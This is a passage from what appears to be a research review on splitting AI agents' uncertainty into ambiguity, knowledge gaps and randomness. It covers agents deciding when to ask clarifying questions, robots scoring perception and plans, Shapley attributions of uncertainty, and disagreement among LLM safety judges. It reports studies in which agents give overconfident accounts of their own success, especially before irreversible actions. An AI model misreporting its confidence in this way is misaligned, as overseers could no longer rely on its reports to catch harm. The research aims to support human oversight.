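*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that difficulties like this make the aleatoric–epistemic split unsuitable for agents. At a given moment in a conversation, nobody could do better than guess what the user meant from the messages so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent could reduce it by asking a question, so it also looks epistemic. The paper draws on Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. On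 that view, the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent stops asking questions, aleatoric afterwards, and epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question.

Kirchhof and colleagues also find that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other outside conversation. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, which makes it as high as it can be, while others define it by how many possibilities remain, which makes it almost zero. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to measure separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so an overseer given both numbers would learn little more than from one.

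They instead treat underspecification as its own category of uncertainty. The task may be unclear, or the user may have left out some context, as when someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. A model that knew every release date would still be uncertain which one the user wanted. They want agents to resolve this uncertainty by asking, and to describe any remaining doubt in words.

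Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the old terms are still useful, for example in choosing training data, provided that authors define them. Yusuf Sale and colleagues defend the terms more strongly, arguing that the split depends on the information available, including whether someone can clarify the prompt. The uncertainty about the logs can therefore be irreducible given the message alone and reducible given the message and a reply, without contradiction.

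I think this answers the argument about conversations, which depends on an uncertainty having one label permanently. It doesn't answer the argument about correlated estimates, because two well-defined quantities can still be impossible to measure separately. It also means the word "aleatoric" is useful to an overseer only if it comes with a statement of what the agent could still find out.

### Three parts, three responses

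Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, build the defense into a formula. Let Z be what the user meant and p_Z the true probabilities of the possible outcomes given that meaning. Let p be the average of p_Z over the possible meanings, and q the model's forecast. R(a, b) is the expected penalty for forecasting b when the true probabilities are a, and D(a, b) = R(a, b) − R(a, a) is the part of the penalty that forecasting a would have avoided. Then

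R(p, q) = E[R(p_Z, p_Z)] + E[D(p_Z, p)] + D(p, q)

| Part | What it measures | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric, E[R(p_Z, p_Z)] | The penalty a perfect forecaster would expect even after learning the meaning | Abstain |
| Specification, E[D(p_Z, p)] | What a perfect forecaster would gain by learning the meaning | Ask the user |
| Epistemic, D(p, q) | The extra penalty because the model's forecast is not perfect | Improve the model |

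The formula holds for any penalty under which an honest forecast is best. If the penalty is logarithmic and the forecast is perfect, the epistemic part is zero and the other two parts are the terms in Hou and colleagues' equation. The term they called epistemic is therefore residual here. This changes the advice, because if the outcome is random even when the meaning is clear, that term stays above zero even for a model with perfect forecasts, and training that model further would be pointless.

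For the logs, let Y be 1 if the deletion does harm and 0 if not, and let the penalty be the squared error. Assume for now that the forecast of 31% is perfect, so there is no epistemic part. The total uncertainty is then the variance of Y, which is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214. Once the meaning of the request is known, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.02 for the debugging logs or 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for the audit logs, an average of 0.130. The specification part is the variance of the two probabilities, 0.02 and 0.60. Each is 0.29 from their mean, so this variance is 0.29² = 0.084.

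Clarification would thus remove 0.084 of the 0.214 variance, or 39%. This share is the first-order index of the request's meaning. It changes only modestly with the choice of penalty, to 38% under the logarithmic penalty and 32% under one that counts only wrong yes-or-no predictions.

The value of asking depends on how bad it is to leave the logs in place. Suppose that is a tenth as bad as the harm. Without asking, the agent should leave the logs alone, with a loss of 0.1. If it asks, then half the time it can delete the debugging logs with an expected loss of 0.02, which lowers the average loss to 0.06. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.04, so the agent should ask unless doing so adds a larger loss.

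### What remains after the user answers

Abstaining because of residual uncertainty is too hasty for an agent that can investigate. Suppose the 60% is the chance that no other copy of the audit records exists. The agent can't tell from the request whether there is one, even once the meaning is clear, so this uncertainty falls in the residual part. But the agent may be able to settle it by searching the archive. Searching after the user has answered would remove 56% of the original variance on average, more than the answer itself removes, and leave 5%. For a safety check, it is better to treat the residual part as everything the user's answer won't settle, and then look within it for facts the agent could check.

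The epistemic part has a different difficulty, which is that nobody knows the true probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues estimate it by comparing several models, treating each in turn as if it were right. Suppose two equally credible models both put the chance of harm at 2% for the debugging logs, but one says 40% and the other 80% for the audit logs. Their overall forecasts are 21% and 41%, still with an average of 31%. The variance now divides as follows:

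| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Residual aleatoric | 0.110 | 51% |
| Specification | 0.094 | 44% |
| Epistemic | 0.010 | 5% |
| Total | 0.214 | 100% |

The specification part rises from 0.084 to 0.094 because this estimate also includes the interaction between the meaning and the choice of model. The two interact because the models disagree only if the user meant the audit logs.

A gap in the agent's knowledge may matter under only one meaning of a request, so an overseer might dismiss an epistemic share of 5% that becomes important once the user clarifies. If the user replies that the audit logs should be deleted, the variance between the two models rises from 0.01 to 0.04. The agent therefore needs to recalculate the parts of its uncertainty after each reply.

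### How well the score detects unclear requests

Vashurin and colleagues tested the decomposition in two text settings. In one, they removed the key information from passages and checked whether the specification score could distinguish damaged passages from intact ones. In the other, they used AmbigQA and had a commercial model write five clarifications for each question. The table compares the AUROC of the specification score with that of the best standard score, which does not account separately for the user's meaning.

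| Models compared | Damaged passages: specification | Best standard score | Ambiguous questions: specification | Best standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Gemma E2B | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Versions of Gemma E4B | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.668 | 0.546 |
| Four different models | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.602 | 0.538 |

The specification score did best in every row, but on the damaged passages it led by less than 0.01 in two rows out of three. A model that has lost the information it needs probably gives varied answers, which any measure of variation will detect. With an ambiguous question, a model can settle on one reading and answer confidently, which may be why the standard scores were close to chance. Ambiguity is the more dangerous case for an agent with permission to delete things. The specification score's result of 0.66 on ambiguous questions means that it still scores a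 clear question higher than an ambiguous one about a third of the time, so it can't be the only safeguard.

The results were similar for images and speech. When gray masks hid part of a picture, the score separated large masks from small ones with an AUROC of 0.66 on one set of images and 0.69 on another, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 for the best standard scores. As the masks grew, only specification's share of the uncertainty rose steadily. With the passages read aloud, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.74.

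Clarifications were less useful for predicting which answers to clear questions would be wrong. In five of six comparisons, a standard score computed without clarifications was the best predictor. On this evidence, generating clarifications is worthwhile when the agent has to decide whether to ask the user what they meant, but not when an overseer wants to know whether an answer is right.

Vashurin and colleagues point out that records of past requests and their outcomes are not enough to determine how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the request. If 31% of past requests to delete old logs ended in harm, the request could have two meanings with very different risks, or one clear meaning with a 31% risk. A person or model therefore has to propose the possible meanings. A model that proposes too narrow a range will understate the uncertainty due to ambiguity, and one that proposes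 implausible meanings can overstate it.

### Ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide the uncertainty by the stage at which it arises. They vary one thing at a time and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes:

- For input ambiguity, they ask the question in five different wordings. The remedy is a clarifying question.
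- For knowledge gaps, they put the question to five slightly retrained copies of the model. The remedy is to look up the answer or add training data.
- For decoding randomness, they run the same model five times. The remedy is to change how the model chooses its words.

The three scores do not add up to a total, and Taparia and colleagues don't intend them to. For instance, an ambiguous question can also make repeated runs differ, so adding the scores may count the same doubt twice.

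Separating out decoding randomness is useful. Gemma 3 27B correctly named John Astin as the voice of a cartoon character when it always chose the likeliest next word, but sometimes named another actor when it chose more randomly. In the three-part formula, such variation would mostly count toward the residual part, where the advice is to abstain, but here changing the decoding setting is enough.

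The measure of ambiguity is less convincing, because the new wordings have to keep the original meaning. "Remove the outdated logs" is ambiguous in the same way as "Delete the old logs". An agent that took both to include the audit records would score 0 for ambiguity, and a clear request could score high if the agent was sensitive to phrasing. Taparia and colleagues are measuring the effect of wording, which an overseer should reduce by averaging or better prompts before asking the user to clarify.

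They tested how well each score predicted wrong answers to trivia questions:

| Model | Wording | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The knowledge score was no better than chance. The five copies were trained from one original model on the same questions, so they probably shared most of its gaps in knowledge. On school mathematics problems, no score exceeded 0.60.

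All the methods so far rely on variation, so they can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. Gemma answered *The Gangster* every time it was asked for Walter Matthau's first film, while the dataset gives *The Kentuckian*. An agent that always reads "old logs" as including the audit records would also show no variation, unless one of the clarifications suggested another reading.

### Agents that rate the request themselves

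Generating clarifications and answering each of them takes too long for an agent that may act dozens of times in one task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tests a faster method. At every step, the agent first rates its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the request allows only one reading to 1 if critical details are missing, and then rates its confidence in the action it has chosen. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or more, it has to ask for clarification instead of acting.

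The experiments used five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half of the tasks were deliberately underspecified. A shopping request might omit the color and material, and a household task might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an underspecified task, it received the full request and continued.

In the comparison methods, the agent gave a single confidence figure, and one method kept the earlier figures in the agent's history. The agent could ask for clarification under these methods too. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column also includes three ordinary benchmarks without deliberate gaps.

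| What the agent reports | F1, household | F1, shop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 0.39 | 0.18 | 28.6% |
| One figure, kept in its history | 0.50 | 0.21 | 27.8% |
| Two figures | 0.68 | 0.46 | 27.0% |

In the household tasks, reporting two figures raised F1 by 73% over the first method and by 36% over the second, but both baselines were weak. When half of the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67, about the same as the best household result and well above the best result in the shop. A fairer test is how often the agents were right about whether to ask. With two figures, they were right 68% of the time in the household and 49% in the shop, which is no better than chance.

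It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having a second number. The prompt for that method included a long explanation of what counts as an underspecified request and required the agent to ask for clarification above the threshold. The other prompts only instructed the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A method with one number and the same explanation might have achieved some of the same gain.

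Asking also did not always help the agent finish. When DeepSeek-v3.2-exp reported two figures, it asked on 93% of the underspecified household tasks, but it also asked on many that were clear. It completed 23% of the tasks, compared with 54% when it reported one figure. The study attributes the overall fall in completed tasks, from 28.6% to 27.0%, to agents focusing their reasoning on whether the request was clear and neglecting the task. That explanation fits the transcripts it describes, but each percentage comes from roughly 2,500 runs, so chance alone could produce the 1.6-point difference.

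### Overconfidence

The agents in that study were overconfident with every method. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and benchmark. Confidence might still help rank runs by how likely they are to fail, but apparent success at this can be misleading. In the standard household benchmark, a score made by multiplying the confidence figures over a run and adjusting for its length seemed to predict failure very well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Random numbers in place of the confidence figures did about as well, because the score tends to fall as a run gets longer and failed runs were longer.

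Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared agents' forecasts of their own success with forecasts based only on the number of steps taken so far. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, answered 300 questions that required several searches. Its forecasts had an average calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.046 for the step-count forecasts, and were only slightly better at ranking successful runs above failed ones (an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.56). The agent was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth, both larger than its average error. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but had twice the calibration error.

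Overconfidence late in a run is a particular safety problem because irreversible actions, such as sending or deleting, often come at the end. Even a well-calibrated self-report may not reflect what drives the action.

All of these experiments measure whether the agent answered correctly or completed its task, not whether asking prevented harm. An agent that misreads a request in the simulated shop buys the wrong shirt, so a threshold for asking that works there could be far too high for a command that deletes audit records. Lin and colleagues note that two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how easily someone could undo the failure, as with opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person. The agent should ask at a much lower level of doubt about the request when nobody can undo the action.

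### Choosing the question

Lin and colleagues describe a rule from Deng and colleagues for deciding what an agent should ask the user. The agent chooses the question q with the largest mutual information I(θ; A_q | h), where θ is the user's intent, A_q is the answer and h is the history so far. It should ask only if the expected gain in information exceeds the burden on the user. Lin and colleagues add that users may not know the facts an agent is missing.

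This rule treats every difference between meanings as equally important, so it can favor the wrong question in a safety check. Suppose "Delete the old logs" could mean debugging logs over 30 days old (40% likely), debugging logs over 90 days old (40%), or everything from the retired server (20%). Acting on either of the first two meanings has a 2% chance of doing harm, and acting on the third has a 60% chance.

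| Question | Information about the intent | Variance in harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean debugging logs over 30 days old?" | 0.97 bits | 0.009 |
| "Do you mean everything from the retired server?" | 0.72 bits | 0.054 |

The rule selects the question about 30 days, but the agent should ask about the server first. Although that question reveals less about what the user wants, it removes six times as much of the variance in harm.

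## A robot's camera: tracing uncertainty to what the system sees

A user can explain what a request means but usually can't correct a robot that misreads the scene in front of it. Suppose a delivery robot has to turn right at a traffic light. It might hit a pedestrian because a parked van blocks the camera's view, or because it plans to make the turn even though the camera shows someone crossing. Looking from another angle would help in the first case, but the second requires a better planner.

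In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) study robots that use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They score perception and planning separately and call both numbers uncertainty scores, although a higher score means the system is more certain.

### Scoring the image with conformal prediction

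An image classifier gives each label a confidence, such as 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "signpost". These confidences are often poorly calibrated. Conformal prediction makes up for this by comparing each new image with the model's record on images that already have correct labels:

1. Collect labeled images that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, subtract the model's confidence in the true label from 1. This nonconformity score is high when the model gave the truth little credence.
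3. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and find the cutoff that 90% of the scores stay within. With 99 images, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose nonconformity score would be within the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.65, the robot keeps every label with a confidence of at least 0.35. For the image above, it keeps both "pedestrian" and "signpost". For a clearer image, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, it keeps only one label. Over many images, the labels it keeps will include the true one at least 90% of the time, as long as new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This holds even if the model is poor, but the robot then keeps more labels.

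Bhatt and colleagues run the procedure backward. They find the cutoff that just excludes the second most likely label. If that label has a confidence of 0.4, the cutoff is 0.6. The perception score is the share of calibration scores below the cutoff.

They describe the result as a lower bound on the probability that the model has identified the objects correctly, which is too strong. The conformal guarantee holds on average over many images, for an error rate chosen in advance, but here each image sets its own error rate. Suppose half the images show daylight scenes, which the model always labels correctly with a confidence of 0.99. The other half show scenes in shadow, where the model always gives two labels confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the likelier label is right only half the time. The nonconformity scores are 0.01 in daylight, 0.4 for the shadow scenes that the model gets right and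 0.6 for those it gets wrong. Since 75% of the scores are below 0.6, every shadow scene gets a perception score of 0.75, even though the model is right about only half of them.

The score also applies only to objects the model has detected. If the model misses the pedestrian behind the van, it produces no confidence score to calibrate.

### Scoring the plan against formal rules

The planning score estimates whether a plan obeys ten driving rules, such as "always wait if there is a pedestrian". The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true always, next or eventually. A program turns the written plan into a chain of states, one for each step, beginning with the objects the model detected in the image. A model checker, software that tests every possible path through the states, then determines whether the plan obeys each rule.

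The checking can be slow because the work grows exponentially with the number of basic facts in the rules. Bhatt and colleagues therefore do it in advance, on plans for 400 simulated images. They also ask the vision-language model whether each plan obeys the rules and record its confidence in "yes". On the road, the robot asks the model the same question and uses the earlier results to convert the model's confidence into a score, without formally checking the plan it is about to carry out.

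If the perception score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits a moment, then takes another picture. It repeats this until the score reaches 0.7. If the planning score is below 0.7, the robot does not carry out the plan.

Refining the model happens before the robot goes into service. Bhatt and colleagues discard images with low perception scores, have the model write plans for the rest, and train it on the plans that pass the formal check. They used 800 simulated images for this and tested the result on 50 real driving scenes:

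| Setup | Perception score | Planning score | Chance that a plan obeys the rules | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | – | – |
| Original model, looking again | 0.936 | 0.306 | 31.6% | 18.0 points |
| Trained on checked plans for all images, looking again | 0.936 | 0.931 | 93.3% | 4.8 points |
| Trained on checked plans for clear images only, looking again | 0.936 | 0.955 | 95.9% | 2.5 points |

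The paper's headline results are that training only on clear images, rather than on all images, reduces variability by up to 40% and increases success, defined as obeying the rules, by about 5%. In the table, success rises by 2.6 points and the standard deviation falls by almost half. Training on checked plans, which doesn't require a perception score, produced a much larger improvement, from 32% to 93%. So separating the two scores accounts for only a small part of the progress.

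The planning score was useful as a last barrier. Four of the 50 plans broke a rule, and all four scored below the 0.7 threshold, so the robot would have withheld them. At most 46 plans remain, and even with no violations among them, the true violation rate could still be about 6%. Bhatt and colleagues do not say how many good plans the threshold would also have stopped.

Stricter thresholds cause more delay. In simulation, raising both thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the chance of obeying the rules from 95.9% to 98.1%, but it also increased the average number of extra looks from 1.2 to 3.6. Whether another look is worth the delay depends on its information value, meaning whether it could change what the robot does.

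### Why the two scores have no total

The perception and planning scores estimate the chances of two different events, so adding them as if they were shares of a total is meaningless. Multiplying them would be correct only if errors in one were unrelated to errors in the other.

The table suggests that perception and planning are related. When the original model looked again, its planning score rose from 0.279 to 0.306, even though the planner was unchanged. A low planning score can therefore have a perceptual cause, and in that case an overseer who retrained the planner would be working on the wrong part.

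A high planning score can be dangerous because the formal check starts from the objects that the model saw. If the model misses a pedestrian, a plan to drive on still passes the check's rules about pedestrians. The score shows only that the plan suits the scene as the model understood it. An overseer should look at the perception score first and treat the planning score as conditional on it.

An experimenter could divide the total variance in harm between perception and planning by taking several pictures of the same scene, having the model write several plans for each, and scoring each plan for harm based on what is really there. The first-order index of the picture is the share of the total variance that lies between the pictures' mean scores. The variance among plans for the same picture comes from the planner, including any interaction between picture and planner.

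### Planners that carry perceptual doubt forward

Bhatt and colleagues' planner treats the image as reliable once the perception score passes 0.7. Several later systems pass the remaining uncertainty to their planners.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) have the robot mark each fact as true, false or unknown, and let its planner choose looking as an action. For example, a robot that has to empty a drawer can plan to open it first and see what is inside. In simulated tasks built from real photographs, the system cleared a drawer in 80% of runs and found empty boxes by weighing them in 70%, while the alternatives succeeded in 0% to 10%. Each task was run only ten times. The alternatives also used GPT-4o, so newer models might do much better without this help.

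This planner assumes that every observation is correct. It can check a fact only if the fact is marked unknown, so it won't recheck a fact after misreading an image. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) instead describes a system that keeps a probability for each fact and gathers more information if that probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. On average, each closer look removed about 29% of the remaining uncertainty, so two looks would remove about half.

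*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceptual errors from changes in the world and from failed actions. Before picking up a cup, the robot asks a vision-language model whether the cup is on the table, using several different wordings. If the answers disagree, or the model reports that the view is insufficient, the robot moves its camera and asks again. After the action, it asks whether it is holding the cup, to detect a failed grasp. The robot completed 88% of tasks in an experiment with 100 real-world trials, compared with 76% and 69% for two other systems. Those systems also differ in ways unrelated to camera use, so the extra camera views may not explain the whole gain.

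The robot has a limited number of viewpoints. When it has used them all, it accepts the majority answer, even if some answers disagree, and the planner receives only "true" or "false". That may be acceptable for picking up a cup, but before an irreversible action the robot should stop and report the disagreement.

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, carry uncertainty about what the robot sees furthest into its planning. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a book on a shelf, but it mistakes a radio behind its empty gripper for a book it is holding. A planner that trusted this reading would send the robot to the shelf empty-handed. Their system instead works out how likely each combination of facts is and looks for a plan that would succeed in all of the most likely combinations.

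Suppose the robot gives an 80% chance that it is holding the book and a 90% chance that a cabinet is open. If these are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Cabinet open | Cabinet closed |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the book | 72% | 8% |
| Not holding the book | 18% | 2% |

If the user requires a plan that covers 90% of the probability, the two cases with an open cabinet are enough, so the plan can assume the cabinet is open but must work whether or not the robot has the book. If the user requires 95%, the plan must also allow for a closed cabinet. In simulated household tasks, this approach succeeded more often than planning from a single reading of the image.

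Its weak point is how it combines images of the same object. It multiplies the odds from each image, so two images that each give an 80% chance produce odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. That is correct if the images are independent evidence. But a radio that looks like a book in one image will probably look like one in the next image from the same angle, so the robot could become nearly certain of a mistake by taking more images from that angle.

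*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) describes other planners that track such probabilities, and a system that estimates a plan's uncertainty to decide whether the robot needs human help. These methods improve what the robot does, but dividing its uncertainty among the uncertain facts would take a further step.

### Dividing one prediction's uncertainty among its features

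A perception score shows that an image is hard to read but not which part makes it hard. Researchers have divided the uncertainty of a single prediction among the input's features by adapting Shapley's method, which averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Shapley effects use the same method to divide variance.

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) measure uncertainty with entropy, as Hou and colleagues did for ambiguous questions. They point out that ordinary explanations of a prediction can miss the cause of its uncertainty. For example, if a quantity has mean X and standard deviation Z, an explanation of the predicted mean attributes the prediction entirely to X, although Z alone determines how uncertain it is.

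For a small example, suppose a robot's model has to decide whether a picture shows a pedestrian. Its entropy depends on whether the light is good or poor and whether the view is clear or blocked, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Light | View | Entropy (bits) | Due to the light | Due to the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clear | 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Good | Blocked | 0.5 | −0.21 | +0.24 |
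| Poor | Clear | 0.3 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Poor | Blocked | 1.0 | +0.21 | +0.31 |

The average entropy is 0.475 bits, and the last two columns divide each picture's difference from that average between the light and the view. For the picture with poor light and a blocked view, the light's share is 0.21, the mean of two increases. Pictures with poor light have an average entropy of 0.65, so considering the light first adds 0.175. Pictures with a blocked view have an average entropy of 0.75, so considering the light after the view adds 0.25.

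Watson and colleagues can also explain epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They run several versions of a model and treat the average entropy within each version as aleatoric and the rest of the total entropy as epistemic.

Their image tests had no correct answer to compare the results with. They trained networks to tell apart similar handwritten digits, such as 3 and 8, and judged by eye whether the highlighted strokes made sense. Two other tests were stricter. In one, they added noise to a randomly chosen feature in each of four datasets, and the method attributed the extra uncertainty to that feature. In the other, they simulated data in which five features determined the average outcome and five others determined the amount of noise around it. The method attributed almost none of the uncertainty to the five features that affected only the average. When half the data was missing,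 it still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 68% of the time.

### Several outputs, and intervals instead of labels

Robots often have to predict several things at once. Suppose two children are standing at the curb and each has a 50% chance of stepping into the road. If they decide independently, the entropy for the pair is 2 bits and the chance that at least one steps out is 75%. If they are holding hands and move together, the entropy is 1 bit and the chance is 50%. Holding hands changes the forecast for the pair but not for either child alone, so a method that explains each child's forecast separately assigns it no importance.

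In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) solve this by explaining the entropy at three levels: each output alone, each output given the earlier ones, and all outputs together. If half of such pairs of children hold hands, the average joint entropy is 1.5 bits. For a pair holding hands, the hand-holding feature then gets an attribution of 0 bits for each child alone and −0.5 bits for the two together.

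They tested this on a simulated forecast with four features, one of which affected only the correlation between outputs. That feature's contribution was zero when they explained the outputs separately and large when they included the dependence between them. They used the formulas that generated the data as the model, so the test shows that the attribution works when the forecast is right but not whether a trained model would learn the right correlations. For one trained model that forecast electricity use, two ways of estimating the entropies gave substantially different results.

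When the prediction is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, conformal prediction gives an interval instead of a set of labels. The simplest interval is the prediction plus or minus a margin large enough to cover the error in, say, 90% of the calibration cases. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) divides the width of the interval among the features. Its method retrains the model on every subset of features and averages how much each feature changes the width. Twelve features require 4,096 models, although randomly sampling the orders in which features are added can reduce the number.

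The simplest interval has the same width for every input, so its attribution is also always the same and can't explain the robot's uncertainty about a particular obstacle. Other intervals are wider where the model predicts larger errors, so their attributions can vary between inputs.

Il Idrissi and colleagues tested two of these on simulated data like Watson and colleagues', with an eleventh feature that had no effect. The attributions for width fell between those for the average outcome and those for its variance. This is expected because a model that lacks a feature affecting the average makes larger errors, which widens the interval. Width therefore reflects everything a feature contributes to accurate prediction, not just its effect on noise.

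### Explaining the predicted variance directly

*Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) uses a simpler method. The method adds a second output to a neural network, so that the network predicts a variance as well as a mean, and applies ordinary explanation tools to the variance.

To create images with a known answer, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas. The white digit set the mean of a random number and the gray digit its standard deviation, and the network had to predict the number. A good explanation of the variance should highlight the gray digit:

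| Explanation method | Share on the gray digit (correct) | Share on the white digit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 94% | 3% |
| Watson and colleagues' method | 55% | 18% |
| SHAP | 54% | 13% |
| CLUE | 43% | 27% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 62% |

Relevance propagation traces the output back through the network layer by layer, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients add up the network's sensitivity along a path from a baseline image to the real one. CLUE looks for a similar image about which the model would be more certain. The first three methods explained the same kind of variance output, but integrated gradients put most of the weight on the wrong digit. An overseer who sees only one highlighted image can't tell whether the weight is in the right place.

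The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A robot that meets an object unlike anything in its training data has mainly epistemic uncertainty, which the predicted variance may not reflect. The method also needs enough data. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, disturbing the three features that the explanations ranked highest barely changed how well the predicted variance tracked the model's errors.

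### One decision or the average over many

An explanation of uncertainty is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it averages over many. In the pedestrian example, each column of contributions averages to zero, because each feature raises the uncertainty in half the pictures and lowers it in the other half. Researchers therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 0.175 bits for the light and 0.275 for the view.

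These averages could help a developer decide whether to buy better lamps or add a second camera. They are less useful to an overseer looking at a single picture. If the light in that picture is good but the view is blocked, the light is already reducing the uncertainty, so a better lamp would not help, even though light matters on average.

A method can also be reliable on average but unreliable in single cases. Iversen and colleagues simulated data with 75 features, five of which determined the noise. Integrated gradients ranked all five at the top when its results were averaged over 200 random cases. In single cases, its top five included 75% of them on average when the noise followed a simple pattern, but only 38% when the pattern was complicated. SHAP also found all five when averaged across cases, but in single cases it found 85% for the simple pattern and 70% for the complicated one.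 Evidence that a method finds the general causes of uncertainty therefore does not by itself justify relying on it for one pending action.

Sobol' indices and Shapley effects are also averages. In the database example, they were averages over the situations the agent considered possible for one deletion, so they could guide a decision about that deletion. The same measures computed from a log of past deletions would describe a typical deletion.

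### From a highlighted region to a question

Suppose an explanation highlights the area around the parked van. The overseer then knows where to look but not what to find out. The model's uncertainty may be about whether a shape is a person or a signpost, whether the person is about to move, or whether the van is parked, and each of these needs a different check. The overseer also can't learn from earlier cases what that part of the image usually means because, as Watson and colleagues note, individual pixels have no stable interpretation from one image to the next.

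The attribution also shows only how an image the robot already has affects the model's uncertainty, whereas a check should reveal something the robot doesn't know. Sometimes the missing evidence is not in the image. In another of Azran and colleagues' examples, a robot has to fetch a bowl from a closed cabinet. No pixel can show the bowl, so the robot has to open the door to find it. A confident mistake may not produce a highlight, because there is little uncertainty to explain.

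The highlighted area becomes useful when someone turns it into an answerable question, such as "Is anyone behind the van?" The planners that keep a probability for each fact already use such questions. Once the robot has probabilities for the answers, an overseer can calculate how much each question contributes to the uncertainty about harm.

Suppose the robot estimates a 20% chance that someone is behind the van and, independently, a 5% chance that the light is red. The harm score is 1 if either is true and 0 otherwise, so the chance of harm is 24%. The first-order index is 0.79 for the person behind the van and 0.17 for the light, so the robot should look behind the van first. Their interaction accounts for only 4% of the variance, far less than in the database example, because either problem alone is enough to cause harm.

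## A panel of safety judges: when the disagreement is about standards

Looking behind the van can settle whether someone is there, but not how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable for the sake of a delivery. Developers now give many such judgments to panels of language models. Studies of disagreement within these panels and among human raters help show whether uncertainty about values can be divided and resolved like uncertainty about facts.

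### What "judge variance" contains

AILuminate is a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that tests whether models' responses cross safety lines in 12 categories of hazard, such as self-harm and violent crime. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* took 36 of its prompts and collected responses from four models, 141 in all after dropping three. Three language-model judges then rated each response safe or unsafe, under several wordings of the instructions and with repeated runs. The variance of the average rating divides as follows:

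| Component | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Some judges are stricter overall |
| Response | 20.8% | Some responses are worse than others in the same category |
| Response by judge | 16.7% | Judges disagree about particular responses |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% | Judges react differently to the wording of the instructions |
| Everything else | 6.3% | Several components, each below 5% |

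The three components that involve the judges add up to 73%, and dropping any one judge leaves that figure between 68% and 83%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe". Most of the variance came from the rest, which were borderline cases where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's average over 141 responses. Averaging divides the response-by-judge variance, which comes from disagreement about particular responses, by 141, but leaves the variance from judges' overall strictness unchanged. In a single verdict, the response-by-judge variance is therefore about 54 times the strictness variance (16.7 × 141 / 43.8). An overseer with one action waiting for approval should worry more about how the judges read that case than about which judge is generally strict.

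The shares also depend on what the judges are evaluating. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that the model under test mattered most and the judge about half as much, but half of the models they tested were versions with refusals deliberately removed. They also argue that much of the difference between judges cancels out when the same judge compares two systems. That helps a buyer choosing between models, but not someone who has to decide whether one action is safe enough.

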